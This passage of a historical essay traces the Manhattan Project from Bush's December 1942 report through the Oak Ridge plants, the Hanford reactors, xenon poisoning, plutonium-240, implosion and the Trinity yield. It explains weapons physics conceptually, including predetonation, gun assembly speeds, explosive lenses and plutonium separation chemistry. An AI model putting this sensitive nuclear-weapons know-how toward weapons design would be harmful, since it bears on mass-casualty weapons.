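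Bush summarised the committee's conclusions for the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff on 15 December in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942). The committee thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and recommended a plant of 4,600 units for about $150 million. It considered the pile more uncertain but possibly the quickest route, and recommended a pilot pile and full-scale piles for about $100 million. It rejected large-scale electromagnetic separation, which would have needed at least 22,000 tanks to make a kilogram a day, and instead proposed a small electromagnetic plant to supply samples for physicists.

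Greenewalt was in the squash court when Fermi started the pile. Smyth calls it "a dramatic coincidence" that the first chain reaction and the review happened at the same time. The committee had already endorsed the pilot pile, and Groves had given Du Pont its instructions the day before, so seeing the pile start was not what persuaded Du Pont and the government to proceed.

The pile's success did not make it the favourite either. Bush's report, which misdates the start-up to 1 December, treats the success mainly as proof that atomic energy could one day drive ships and power stations. Bush doubted that the pile was the quickest route to a bomb, though he thought it unwise to drop a method that Germany appeared to be pursuing. He also warned that plutonium might not explode. Physicists would need about half a kilogram of it to be reasonably sure that it would, far more than Chicago Pile-1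 could ever make.

Bush saw a good chance of producing a bomb a month by the first half of 1945, and only an extremely small chance of doing so before June 1944. He estimated the total cost at around $400 million and asked for $315 million beyond the $85 million already available. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale diffusion and plutonium plants, a smaller electromagnetic plant and the production of heavy water. (The Department of Energy history gives the sum as $500 million.)

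That history calls Roosevelt's approval "inevitable" after so many earlier decisions. This is easier to say in hindsight, since a failed pile would surely have made officials reconsider the $100 million for plutonium. But the case for the uranium plants would have changed little. If Chicago Pile-1 had failed because uranium-238 or impurities absorbed too many neutrons, the failure would have given no evidence about the behaviour of fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235.

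### The uranium route and the Hiroshima bomb

The first demonstration of the electromagnetic process was about as feeble as the pile's. The process sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so the two isotopes reach different collectors. In 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. An early plan for the Oak Ridge plant called for 100 grams a day from 2,000 beams, so each beam had to separate uranium-235 about half a million times as fast as the laboratory instrument.

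Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, led the development of electromagnetic separation. The Army broke ground for the plant on 18 February 1943, while he and his colleagues were still changing the design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnet windings. In December the first oval of tanks failed when rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited its magnets, and Groves shut it down. The second oval ran only sporadically. By the end of February 1944 it had made about 200 grams of uranium that was 12 per cent uranium-235, far too little and not pure enough for a bomb.

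The gaseous diffusion plant was in worse trouble. Its barriers had to resist a corrosive gas and have millions of submicroscopic holes in every square inch, and construction began in 1943 before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. That summer Groves gave up on having the plant produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. It would enrich the uranium to about 50 per cent, and the electromagnetic plant would enrich it the rest of the way. In the spring of 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told him about a process the Navy was developing, which concentrated the lighter isotope near the hot wall of a tall, narrow space between two pipes. Groves had a plant of this kind built at Oak Ridge to supply slightly enriched uranium to the other processes.

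No single process would have been enough in time, but the combination worked. In his memorandum, Groves based his plans on a "gun type" bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. He expected the first to be ready around 1 August 1945 and thought a full test unnecessary. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) puts its enriched uranium at about 64 kilograms. The United States dropped this bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August without having tested one like it.

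If the pile had failed and the uranium work had gone ahead unchanged, the first nuclear explosion would have taken place over Hiroshima, 978 days after 2 December 1942. This would have been three weeks later than the Trinity test, which took place after 957 days.

This comparison has limits. The uranium plants barely produced enough material for a bomb before the war ended, and a failed pile might have made officials trust the physicists' other predictions less, though it would also have freed engineers and materials for Oak Ridge. The pile made a much larger difference to the number of bombs. Groves expected a second uranium bomb only by the end of 1945 and another about every sixty days after that, whereas the Trinity device and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August both used plutonium.

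### What the speed cost

By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion, according to the Department of Energy history. Other totals are nearer $2 billion, depending on the closing date and what they include. Most of the money paid for buildings and equipment. Groves put capital investment up to 30 June 1945 at $1.595 billion, according to a document in the collection of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. Time magazine put the workforce at 125,000, close to the mid-1944 peak.

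Roughly three fifths of the project's money went to Oak Ridge, about one fifth to Hanford and 4 per cent to Los Alamos. The uranium-separation plants alone cost about a billion dollars, more than twice as much as the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford. The work that grew out of Chicago Pile-1 therefore accounted for the smaller part of the spending.

The cost forecasts were much worse than the time forecasts. From November 1941 the official estimates for the first bombs stayed between 1944 and 1945, but the expected cost rose from at most $130 million to $400 million a year later, and the final cost was five times that. Bush's December 1942 report gave two reasons for the rise to $400 million. The estimated size of an efficient bomb had grown from 5 to 10 kilograms to about 25, so the plants had to be larger. Bush had also hoped to reduce the four methods to one or two within six months,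 but had felt safe dropping only the centrifuge.

Barak attributes most of the cost to the schedule. The project usually pursued several approaches at once instead of choosing one, and it put saving time ahead of saving money. This account fits the record at Oak Ridge, where Groves responded to nearly every setback by enlarging a plant or adding another process. The whole project cost nearly 1 per cent of a year's national output.

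### How far the pile led to the bomb

The government committed to the bomb programme as a whole before the Chicago pile worked, so the pile's success did not prompt that decision. Roosevelt had approved the Academy's report almost eleven months before the start-up, and the project's leaders had chosen full-scale production before Fermi's crews laid the first layer of the pile. Trinity came 44 months after the Academy report and 34 months after the appointment of Groves. The 31 months from the pile to Trinity measure how long one part of the programme took to finish after the rest was under way.

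For plutonium, however, the claim is largely true. Without a chain reaction in natural uranium, there would have been no Hanford, no Trinity test in July 1945 and no Nagasaki bomb. The pile also removed the doubt that Du Pont's managers had put first. According to OSTI, Du Pont used information from Chicago Pile-1 for the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, and the Chicago scientists used it to design the Hanford piles. OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical* records that Groves later called the start-up the single most important scientific event in the development of atomic power.

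The success also made firmer planning possible, and by January 1943, Smyth writes, it was "clearly time to formulate more definite plans" for production. One of the first changes was the location. Groves had meant to put the production piles in Tennessee, but Bush warned in his December report that they might endanger the surrounding community and should be built in an isolated area. In January Groves chose Hanford, a thinly populated area beside the Columbia River, whose cold water could carry away the heat of full-scale piles.

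## 1943 to early 1945: from half a watt to 250 megawatts

When Groves chose Hanford in January 1943, Chicago Pile-1 was still the only working pile. The project reached production scale in two large steps. X-10, a pilot pile at Oak Ridge, started 337 days after Chicago Pile-1, and B, Hanford's first production pile, started 327 days after X-10. The Trinity test came 293 days after B started. Most of the dates and powers in the table come from Reed, and the last two columns use the highest power listed for each pile.

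| Pile | Start-up | Days after Chicago Pile-1 | Cooling | Power | Multiple of 0.5 W | Multiple of 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 2 December 1942 | 0 | none | 0.5 W, then 200 W | 400 | 1 |
| CP-2 | 20 March 1943 | 108 | none | about 1 kW, briefly 140 kW | 280,000 | 700 |
| X-10 | 4 November 1943 | 337 | air | 1 MW by design, 4 MW by July 1944 | 8 million | 20,000 |
| Hanford B | 26 September 1944 | 664 | river water | 250 MW | 500 million | 1.25 million |
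| Hanford D | 11 December 1944 | 740 | river water | 250 MW | 500 million | 1.25 million |
| Hanford F | 25 February 1945 | 816 | river water | 250 MW | 500 million | 1.25 million |

CP-2 was Chicago Pile-1 rebuilt. Workers moved the graphite and uranium to a forest preserve outside the city, restacked them as a box in 21 days, and put five feet of concrete around the sides. Physicists used CP-2 to measure how materials capture neutrons, to test shielding and instruments, and to train operators.

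A test pile at Hanford, known as 305, followed in the spring of 1944. Its core was a graphite cube 16 feet on a side, and staff used it to check graphite, uranium and aluminium tubes before they went into the production piles. Soviet physicists later copied it for their first reactor. Two more small reactors started that May. One was a tank of enriched-uranium solution at Los Alamos, which ran at about a twentieth of a watt. The other was CP-3 near Chicago, which used heavy water and produced about 300 kilowatts.

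### What the power ratios measure

The B Reactor's 250 megawatts was 500 million times the half watt of Chicago Pile-1's first run and 1.25 million times the 200 watts of its run ten days later. The Nuclear Museum puts the ratio at more than a million, which fits a comparison with the later run.

A critical pile runs at whatever power its operators let it reach, so neither starting point shows much about the pile itself, and the first factor of 400 needed no new equipment. CP-2 contained the same materials and, behind its concrete shielding, ran for short periods at 140 kilowatts, 700 times the most that Fermi had allowed in the squash court. B's 250 megawatts was only about 1,800 times CP-2's power.

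The piles also grew far less than their power did. X-10 had about 675 tons of graphite, less than twice as much as Chicago Pile-1, and started with about 35 tons of uranium metal, but its design power was 5,000 times Fermi's 200 watts. Most of the gain came from removing more heat and shielding people from more radiation. This was hard enough that Smyth called the proposed extrapolations "staggering". He thought nobody sensible would attempt such an enlargement in one stage in peacetime.

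### Cooling with river water

At the end of 1942 the Chicago laboratory still planned to cool the production piles with helium, which absorbs almost no neutrons and does not corrode uranium. According to Esposito and Pisanti, the laboratory was working from a design by the engineers T. V. Moore and M. Leverett. The helium pile needed a sealed steel container around the graphite, and its cooling system was proving very hard to design. In January 1943 the laboratory described a water-cooled pile that could run at up to 500 megawatts, and by mid-February work on the helium version had stopped.

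Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing 250 megawatts with water that warms by 50 degrees Celsius takes a flow of about 1.2 tonnes a second, which a large river can easily supply. X-10 ran at 4 megawatts with two large fans. Cooling B with air no hotter than in X-10 would have taken about 125 such fans.

But water absorbs neutrons. A lattice of pure uranium metal could sustain a chain reaction despite the loss of neutrons, but the loss was large. When the crew first loaded B without water, it became critical with 400 of its 2,004 tubes filled, but it needed more than 800 once they let the water in. A sudden loss of water would therefore have raised k just as the uranium lost its cooling, so the piles needed enough control and safety rods to shut them down even when dry.

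The cooling water also left a film on the tubes and the slugs inside them. Engineers added chemicals to limit the film, but after four months it was noticeably obstructing the flow through B, according to the Manhattan District's (1946) history of Hanford's operation. In January 1945 operators scoured about half the tubes by adding diatomaceous earth, a fine abrasive powder, to the water.

### Canning the uranium

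Each production pile held more than 60,000 pieces of uranium, called slugs, in aluminium tubes with water flowing around them. At full power a slug gave off about 4 kilowatts of heat on average, more than most electric kettles do. Every slug was sealed in an aluminium can to keep the water from corroding the uranium and to keep radioactive fission products out of the river. The can also had to be bonded to the uranium, because a gap would slow the flow of heat into the water. If a can leaked, the slug could swell and jam in its tube.

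Canning the slugs nearly delayed the whole plant. According to the Manhattan District, all available technical staff at Hanford and under the Chicago laboratory worked on the problem from the summer of 1943 to the summer of 1944, and for many months they made little progress. The method that finally worked was to dip each slug in molten bronze, then in tin, then in an alloy of aluminium and silicon, and press it into a can partly filled with the same alloy. A welder then sealed the cap under argon.

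Inspectors tested every bond by coating the can with a white crystalline film and heating its surface. The film melted where a poor bond kept the heat from passing into the uranium. The project had also made slugs without the bond, in case the better method was not ready. It did not need them for B, because Hanford had made enough bonded slugs to load the pile by mid-September 1944.

### Separating plutonium by remote control

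Hanford still had to separate the plutonium from the uranium. It later limited its slugs to about 200 grams of plutonium per tonne of uranium, because longer irradiation produced too much of the unwanted isotope plutonium-240. At that concentration, extracting 6 kilograms of plutonium means dissolving at least 30 tonnes of uranium mixed with intensely radioactive fission products.

The chemists Stanley Thompson and Glenn Seaborg based their method on a difference that Hayes explains: plutonium that has lost four electrons comes out of solution with solid bismuth phosphate, but plutonium that has lost six stays dissolved. Operators dissolved the slugs in acid and used bismuth phosphate to carry the plutonium out, leaving the uranium behind. They then redissolved the solid, converted the plutonium to the form that stays dissolved, and added phosphate again. This time the plutonium stayed in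 the liquid, and the fission products that had come along with it settled out. Repeating the cycle made the plutonium purer.

Chemists had to work out most of the process on minute amounts of plutonium, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, written for the government and Du Pont. Going from those samples to a factory was as large a step as the increase in reactor power, and radiation made it harder because nobody could approach the equipment once it was in use.

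X-10's separation building was the first plant designed to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. *A diamond in Dogpatch* (Greene, 2018) describes six cells with thick concrete walls, which held dissolvers, precipitators and centrifuges that staff ran from control panels outside. Slugs from the pile reached the building through a flooded tunnel. The plant processed 299 batches and recovered about 90 per cent of the plutonium, according to the Manhattan District's history of X-10 (1946).

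### What X-10 could teach Hanford

X-10 was meant to be a small version of the production piles. Its air cooling was a reasonable substitute for helium cooling, but not for water cooling. When the Hanford design changed from helium to water, the designers left X-10 as it was because redesigning it would have delayed the few grams of plutonium that researchers urgently needed.

Du Pont began construction in February 1943, and the pile started on 4 November. Within days it was running at 500 kilowatts. The operators then raised its power by removing heat more effectively. In March 1944 they spread the uranium over 709 channels instead of 459, which made the centre less hot relative to the rest. They also plugged unused channels to direct air past the uranium. Better-welded cans allowed the hottest uranium slugs to reach 200 degrees Celsius. By May the pile was running at 1,800 kilowatts. Larger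 fans, installed in June and July, raised its power to 4,000 kilowatts, four times what it was designed for.

The first separated plutonium, 1.5 milligrams, came in December 1943. X-10 had made several grams by March 1944 and over 320 grams by the time production ended in January 1945. That is about a twentieth of what a bomb needed, and at 4 megawatts the pile would have taken around five years to make enough for one. Its plutonium was valuable for research. Scientists at Los Alamos learned from samples how much plutonium-240 a pile makes, and they had to change the design of the bomb as a result.

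Greene considers the chemical separation tests X-10's most important contribution to Hanford. The project had planned eight separation plants there but built only three, largely because of improvements made at X-10. More than 390 of Hanford's staff trained at the pilot plant. Engineers also tested canned slugs in a few water-filled tubes inside X-10 and used the reactor's radiation to test sections of Hanford's planned shield, which was made of steel and a dense wood board called Masonite.

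Most of this information came too late to shape the basic design, because construction of B officially began on 27 August 1943, ten weeks before X-10 started up. Design continued during construction. The Manhattan District's volume on Hanford's design (1946) covers the period from the first requirements in February 1943 to the final drawings in March 1945, when all three piles were already running.

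### Xenon poisoning

The most serious problem at B had not appeared at X-10. Fermi put in the first slug on 13 September 1944, and the pile began running at power late on 26 September, with 901 tubes loaded. The operators raised it to about 9 megawatts, more than any earlier pile had reached. Within hours the power began to fall. They withdrew the control rods to compensate, but by the evening of 28 September the reaction had stopped. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that it had started again by the next morning.

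The recovery suggested that something in the pile was absorbing neutrons and then disappearing by radioactive decay. The delay before the power fell suggested that most of this absorber formed slowly from another substance made by fission. John Wheeler, a physicist working with Du Pont, and Fermi soon identified the absorber as xenon-135. Fission produces tellurium-135, which decays within minutes to iodine-135. Half of the iodine turns into xenon in just under seven hours, and half of the xenon decays in about nine. The Manhattan District reports that xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any element known before.

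Seaborg and others had recognised by 1942 that fission products might poison a pile. In early 1944, researchers at X-10 measured how strongly two suspected poisons, samarium and gadolinium, absorb neutrons. According to the Manhattan District, they expected no serious difficulty. They had not tested xenon-135, whose effect depends on the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second.

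A xenon-135 nucleus can disappear either by decaying or by capturing a neutron, and only the capture harms the chain reaction. If λ is the rate of decay, φ the flux and σ a measure of how readily xenon captures neutrons, the share of xenon nuclei that capture one is

σφ / (λ + σφ)

At low flux, nearly all the xenon decays before capturing a neutron. With modern constants, capture and decay are equally likely at a flux of about 8 × 10^12. X-10's power and uranium load imply an average flux of about 10^11 at 1 megawatt, so roughly one xenon nucleus in a hundred captured a neutron. Since about 6 per cent of fissions lead to xenon-135, this lowered k by only about 0.04 per cent. Operators could easily offset so small a change by moving a rod, without noticing that it had a separate cause. In B at 250 megawatts, the average flux would be about 4 × 10^12, so around a third of the xenon would capture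 a neutron and k would fall by more than 1 per cent.

At 9 megawatts the loss in B was much smaller, between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. It stopped the reaction because the crew had loaded fewer than half the tubes and had little surplus reactivity. In a test with 903 tubes, the output had taken about half a minute to grow 2.7-fold, which corresponds to a k of only about 1.0014. X-10 had reached a similar flux that summer at 4 megawatts, but it had unused channels, and its operators could add uranium or adjust the rods. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* says that the poison had not been observable at earlier power levels, though the calculation suggests that at 4 megawatts it was easy to miss but no longer negligible.

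### The spare tubes

The remedy was more uranium, and B had room for it. The physicists had originally calculated that the pile needed 1,500 tubes, but Du Pont had built it with 2,004. Accounts differ on whom to credit. Dale Babcock of Du Pont says in a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum that, late in the design, he and his colleague George Graves warned a company director that the pile would probably fall short of 250 megawatts. They proposed the extra tubes when the shield blocks, which needed holes for them, were almost ready to ship. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* also credits Graves, whose colleagues had teased him for his caution. The letter in Physics Today instead credits an engineer named Worthington with adding one third to the capacity, which it describes as normal practice in chemical engineering.

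With xenon identified, the physicists could calculate how much power each load of uranium would allow. They found that 901 tubes could sustain about 3 megawatts and predicted 216 megawatts for all 2,004. The crew added uranium in stages, and B ran at 125 megawatts with 1,595 tubes in December and reached 215 megawatts with all the tubes loaded on 15 January 1945. It reached its design power on 4 February, after neutrons had destroyed some of the absorbing impurities and enough plutonium had formed to add its own fissions.

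Without the extra tubes, Hanford would probably still have made plutonium, but much more slowly. A pile with 1,500 tubes would have run at less than half its design power, since B reached only 125 megawatts with 1,595. Three such piles would have taken about three weeks or more to make enough for one bomb, instead of about ten days. Adding tubes after start-up would have meant cutting new channels through a radioactive pile and its shield.

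Xenon delayed full power at B, which took 131 days from start-up to reach 250 megawatts. Knowing about xenon helped bring the next two piles to full power sooner. D, which started with a full load, took about two months, and F took eleven days. High power also caused gradual damage, because neutrons made the graphite expand, as physicists had suspected they might. In March 1946 the Army began shutting B down so that all three piles would not wear out at the same time.

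### A bomb's worth a month

At 250 megawatts, one pile made 180 to 225 grams of plutonium a day, based on a yield of 0.72 to 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. That comes to 5.4 to 6.8 kilograms in thirty days, or about enough for one bomb.

Hayes gives about six weeks for the irradiation at B, while the Nuclear Museum gives an average of 100 days, followed by about 90 days of cooling under water. The first batches were processed faster. Workers removed about six tons of lightly irradiated uranium in late December 1944, and *The Manhattan Project* reports that highly purified plutonium was ready by the end of January. Given its short exposure, that uranium probably contained only 200 to 250 grams of plutonium, which is why Hanford's first shipments to Los Alamos, in February 1945, were far too small for a bomb.

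On 28 March, reactors B, D and F each ran at 250 megawatts at the same time for the first time. Together they produced 540 to 675 grams of plutonium a day, enough for a bomb roughly every ten days once the uranium had cooled and the separation plants had processed it.

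## 1944 to July 1945: from plutonium to the Trinity explosion

By the spring of 1945 Hanford was making enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days, but a lump of plutonium does not explode by itself. A piece smaller than the critical mass only gives off some heat and radiation. If pieces are brought together slowly to exceed the critical mass, the metal begins to react before they are fully assembled, then heats up, expands and stops reacting before much of it has split. A bomb therefore has to go from subcritical to strongly supercritical so fast that no stray neutron starts the chain reaction on the way. Physicists call a premature start predetonation.

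### The plutonium gun

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, its staff planned to use a gun that would fire one subcritical piece of plutonium into another. They thought this was simpler and far more certain than the alternatives (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). The design, code-named Thin Man, was 17 feet (5 metres) long, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021).

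The gun had to be very fast because plutonium produces stray neutrons. Each gram emits about two billion alpha particles a second, and these can knock neutrons out of any light elements in the metal. The chemists therefore had to keep three light elements below one part per million. The gun had to fire at about 3,000 feet (900 metres) a second, close to the limit for standard guns, and still be light enough for an aircraft to carry. Even at that speed, the projectile would take about a ten-thousandth of a second to cover its last 10 centimetres, long enough for 10,000 generations of fast neutrons.

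The official Los Alamos history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, records that the first guns arrived in March 1944 and that engineers had thoroughly proved them by August. By then, the engineers could no longer use the guns for plutonium.

### Plutonium-240

Stray neutrons can also come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck. Emilio Segrè, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, measured this at Berkeley in plutonium made with a cyclotron. His detectors were so sensitive that the lights raised the daytime count, according to *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*. By June 1943 his group had found no more than five spontaneous fissions per kilogram each second. At that rate, several kilograms had well under a 1 per cent chance of a spontaneous fission during the gun's last ten-thousandth of a second.

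Cyclotron plutonium gave a misleading result because it had been exposed to relatively few neutrons. When a plutonium-239 nucleus captures a neutron without splitting, it becomes plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously far more often. Making plutonium-240 from uranium-238 takes two neutron captures, so its share rises the longer the material stays in a pile. Seaborg had warned of this, and several researchers had worried that even 1 per cent might be dangerous. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet little boy and spontaneous fission*, says that physicists expected high rates of spontaneous fission but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 a reactor makes.

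The first plutonium from X-10, the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, went to Los Alamos in April 1944. By then Segrè's group had moved to a log cabin in a canyon 14 miles from the main laboratory to protect its instruments from disturbances. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of the laboratory, Hoddeson and Westfall (2010) describe three graduate students at the cabin puzzling over an oscilloscope trace from a plutonium sample. The rate of spontaneous fission was five times what was expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). The rate would be even higher in Hanford's plutonium, because it would spend longer in a more intense flow of neutrons.

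The amounts of plutonium-240 were small. In the wartime laboratory report *Isotopic Constitution of Plutonium*, Bartlett and Swinehart measured the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 in four samples with different neutron exposures. It ranged from about 0.12 per cent, in a sample irradiated at Oak Ridge, to about 1 per cent. In the core of the Trinity device, all isotopes other than plutonium-239 together made up less than 1 per cent, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021). Nagamiya's claim that Segrè's group found 18 to 20 per cent in April 1944 cannot be right, because such levels are typical of fuel that has spent years in a power station.

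A plutonium-240 content of one per cent was enough to rule out the gun design. Calculated with modern constants, such plutonium undergoes nearly 5,000 spontaneous fissions per kilogram each second, about a thousand times Segrè's limit for the cyclotron samples. Several kilograms would produce two or three fissions in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the pieces met, so the bomb would almost certainly predetonate. Like the xenon that stopped Hanford's first pile, plutonium-240 became a problem only when piles ran at high power. Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed the problem because it made only micrograms of plutonium.

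### Implosion

Removing the plutonium-240 would have taken another isotope-separation plant on the scale of those at Oak Ridge, and there was no time to build one. On 17 July 1944 the project stopped work on the plutonium gun, according to the Department of Energy. The laboratory's only other method was implosion, which the official history calls "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one". On 20 July Oppenheimer told his administrative board to give implosion "all possible priority".

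Implosion squeezes a single subcritical sphere until it becomes supercritical. Detonators set off a shell of explosive around the core at many points at once. A detonation wave spreads from each point, and "explosive lenses", blocks that combine different explosives, reshape these waves into one that converges on the core from all sides. The pressure compresses the metal, so its nuclei sit closer together and a neutron is more likely to hit one before it escapes. This raises k well above 1. A small neutron source, the initiator, then starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Implosion is much faster than the gun method, so a neutron from plutonium-240 has far less time to start the reaction early.

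Los Alamos already had some experience with implosion. In April 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer heard the idea mentioned in Serber's introductory lectures and began testing it by using explosives to crush iron pipes. His colleagues regarded the work as a backup. That September the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a larger charge would assemble the core faster and compress it, so each bomb would need less plutonium. The laboratory's governing board raised the programme's priority on 28 October, almost nine months before the gun failed.

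In those months the staff mostly learned how difficult implosion was. High-speed photographs of imploding cylinders showed jets of material moving ahead of the rest, and some of the staff wondered whether the jets were an optical illusion. Nobody could interpret the results of calculations done by hand. The theorists made progress only after April 1944, when they received the IBM punched-card machines they had ordered for a different problem. Seidel's *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* recounts how the explosives group came to see that it needed lenses. James Tuck, a British physicist who had worked on focusing detonation waves, led their development, and von Neumann suggested a workable design. In May 1944 Luis Alvarez and his student Lawrence Johnston devised a way to fire all the detonators together, though making it reliable took much longer.

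The experimenters also had to invent ways to observe the inside of an explosion. They tried flash X-rays, magnetic fields, electric pins that registered when the moving metal reached them, and radioactive sources whose signals changed as the sphere collapsed. In the spring of 1944 George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist in charge of the explosives, joked that the test would fail in November or December and that he would then go mad and be locked up.

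After the gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. On 14 August 1944 he formally set up two new divisions, one under the physicist Robert Bacher to design the bomb and one under Kistiakowsky for the explosives. Within a year the staff grew from about 1,100 to more than 2,500.

Plutonium was also hard to work with. According to Hutterer, an editor at Los Alamos, technicians cast a 100-gram ball of it in January 1945, expecting the metal to behave like uranium. By the next day the ball had warped, cracked and split in two.

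Chicago Pile-1 contributed little to any of this. The core's design did depend on neutron physics, but it was the physics of fast neutrons in a small mass of metal. The rest drew on explosives chemistry, fluid dynamics and precision casting. *Chicago Pile-1* (Steeves, 2022) quotes the Los Alamos historian Roger Meade, who calls the pile's success "the crucial proof" that an atomic bomb was possible. The pile did prove that a chain reaction could make plutonium, but more than nineteen months later nobody knew whether the plutonium could be assembled fast enough to explode.

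### What set the date

In a new timetable on 7 August 1944, Groves promised the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, small implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. In March 1945 the project approved a design and scheduled a test for 4 July, according to *The Manhattan Project*. In June Oppenheimer admitted to his group leaders that "none of us felt that date could be met".

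The laboratory's own account, Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of moulds for casting full-scale lenses, which held up the lenses, and to a tight supply of plutonium. On 9 June the committee overseeing the implosion work concluded that 13 July was the earliest possible date for the test and 23 July the probable one. Enough plutonium had arrived by about 29 June. On 30 June the committee reviewed the schedules of all the divisions and chose 16 July.

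The explosives remained a problem until the last week. Kistiakowsky's division did not have enough sound castings for both the Trinity device and an identical one without plutonium, which the laboratory planned to fire two days earlier to check the implosion. He spent most of a night opening air pockets in flawed castings with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive.

Politics and weather also affected the date. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and his officials wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. The project's meteorologist would have preferred 18 to 21 July.

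The lenses and the plutonium were ready at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which set the date of the test. A working gun-type bomb might not have brought the test forward by much, because it would have needed more plutonium than an implosion bomb. Either way, the 957 days do not measure how long it takes to get from a pile to a bomb, because for the last 364 of them the plutonium programme depended on a second invention, implosion. Without it, Hanford's plutonium would have had no military use in 1945.

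### The Trinity test

Kenneth Bainbridge, the Harvard physicist who directed the test, gave two reasons for holding it. There was an "enormous step" from theory and partial experiments to a practical bomb, and if the first bomb used over enemy territory failed, the enemy might recover the plutonium.

His team first rehearsed with about 100 tons of TNT, which they set off on a 20-foot tower on 7 May 1945. Tubes running through the stack held dissolved fission products from a Hanford slug. The rehearsal let the team calibrate their instruments and see where radioactive debris would go, but they lost some data because a stray electrical signal set off the charge a quarter of a second early. Afterwards they built 20 miles of paved road and a new communication system, because the staff had complained about the existing roads and communications.

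The Trinity device had a core of about 6 kilograms of plutonium. When the crew assembled the device at the site, the core did not fit because heat from its own radioactivity had made it expand. They left the core in contact with the rest of the device for a minute or two until the temperatures evened out, and it slid in. Overnight rain delayed the test by an hour and a half, and the device exploded on top of a 100-foot tower at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July.

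The scientists had disagreed widely about the likely yield. In an informal betting pool, the physicist Edward Teller chose 45,000 tons of TNT and Oppenheimer reputedly chose 200. Kistiakowsky recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he bet on about 1,000 tons; he trusted his lenses but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations. The physicist I. I. Rabi won with 18,000 tons, a number he picked only because others had taken all the low ones. According to Atomic Archive, the official estimate on 10 July put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons.

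Fermi made one of the first measurements of the explosion. He dropped scraps of paper and, from how far the blast wave moved them, estimated a yield of about 10 kilotons (10,000 tons of TNT). Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, points out that this is about half the accepted figure, which also includes heat and radiation that did not contribute to the blast.

The accepted figures come from chemistry. If a sample of debris contains P atoms of unsplit plutonium and the products of F fissions, then the fraction of plutonium that split is

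F / (P + F)

Multiplying the fraction of the plutonium that fissioned by the mass of the core and by 18.2 kilotons per kilogram gives the energy from the plutonium. This fraction is hard to measure because plutonium and the fission products do not all condense from the fireball in the same way, so samples can contain the wrong mixture. The official yield was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 kilotons from 1963 (Hutterer, 2022, *Revising Trinity*).

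Selby and colleagues improved on these figures by measuring molybdenum in thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. The explosion had produced radioactive forms of zirconium, which condenses much as plutonium does. These had long since decayed into stable molybdenum, leaving an excess of certain molybdenum isotopes of only a few hundredths of a per cent. From this excess they calculated a yield of 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, and proposed it as the new official value.

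More recently, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured radioactive caesium and plutonium in four purchased samples and obtained a much lower yield of 9.1 kilotons, with an uncertainty of 4.5. They attribute this yield to the plutonium core alone and accept 21 kilotons as the total. They also assumed that caesium and plutonium entered the glass in equal proportion, although caesium is much more volatile, and they say this assumption makes their result too low. The figure from Selby's team is therefore the best available, and is less than a fifth above the official one.

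About 14.5 kilotons of Trinity's official 21-kiloton yield came from the core, and the rest came from the natural uranium around it. To produce its share, about 0.8 kilograms of plutonium split, or 13 per cent of the core. Only about 1.4 per cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split, according to Nagamiya.

### A trillion times the energy

The first run of Chicago Pile-1 released roughly 90 joules, enough to power a half-watt bulb for three minutes. About 60 joules came from the final rise to half a watt, and the rest is an allowance for the hours below critical and the fading of the reaction after shutdown. Trinity, 957 days later, released 21 kilotons, or 8.8 × 10^13 joules, about a trillion times as much. That ratio is a poor measure of how far the technology had advanced.

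As with the power ratios, the result depends on the starting point. The 200-watt run ten days later released up to 720,000 joules, and the increase from that run is only about a hundred millionfold.

Trinity was new in how fast it released energy, not in how much. The bomb released its energy in well under a millionth of a second, and achieving that speed required a separate invention. Hanford's B Reactor, at its design power of 250 megawatts, had been releasing as much energy as Trinity about every four days since February 1945.

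There were no intermediate bombs, so the ratio does not describe a trend either. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Here be dragons* that a critical assembly that nothing holds together should release no more energy than a few pounds of TNT. The first device that held its core together long enough released as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. Most of the factor of 10^12 comes from the physics of a fast chain reaction, in which forty doublings take less than half a microsecond.

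### How much theory explains the success

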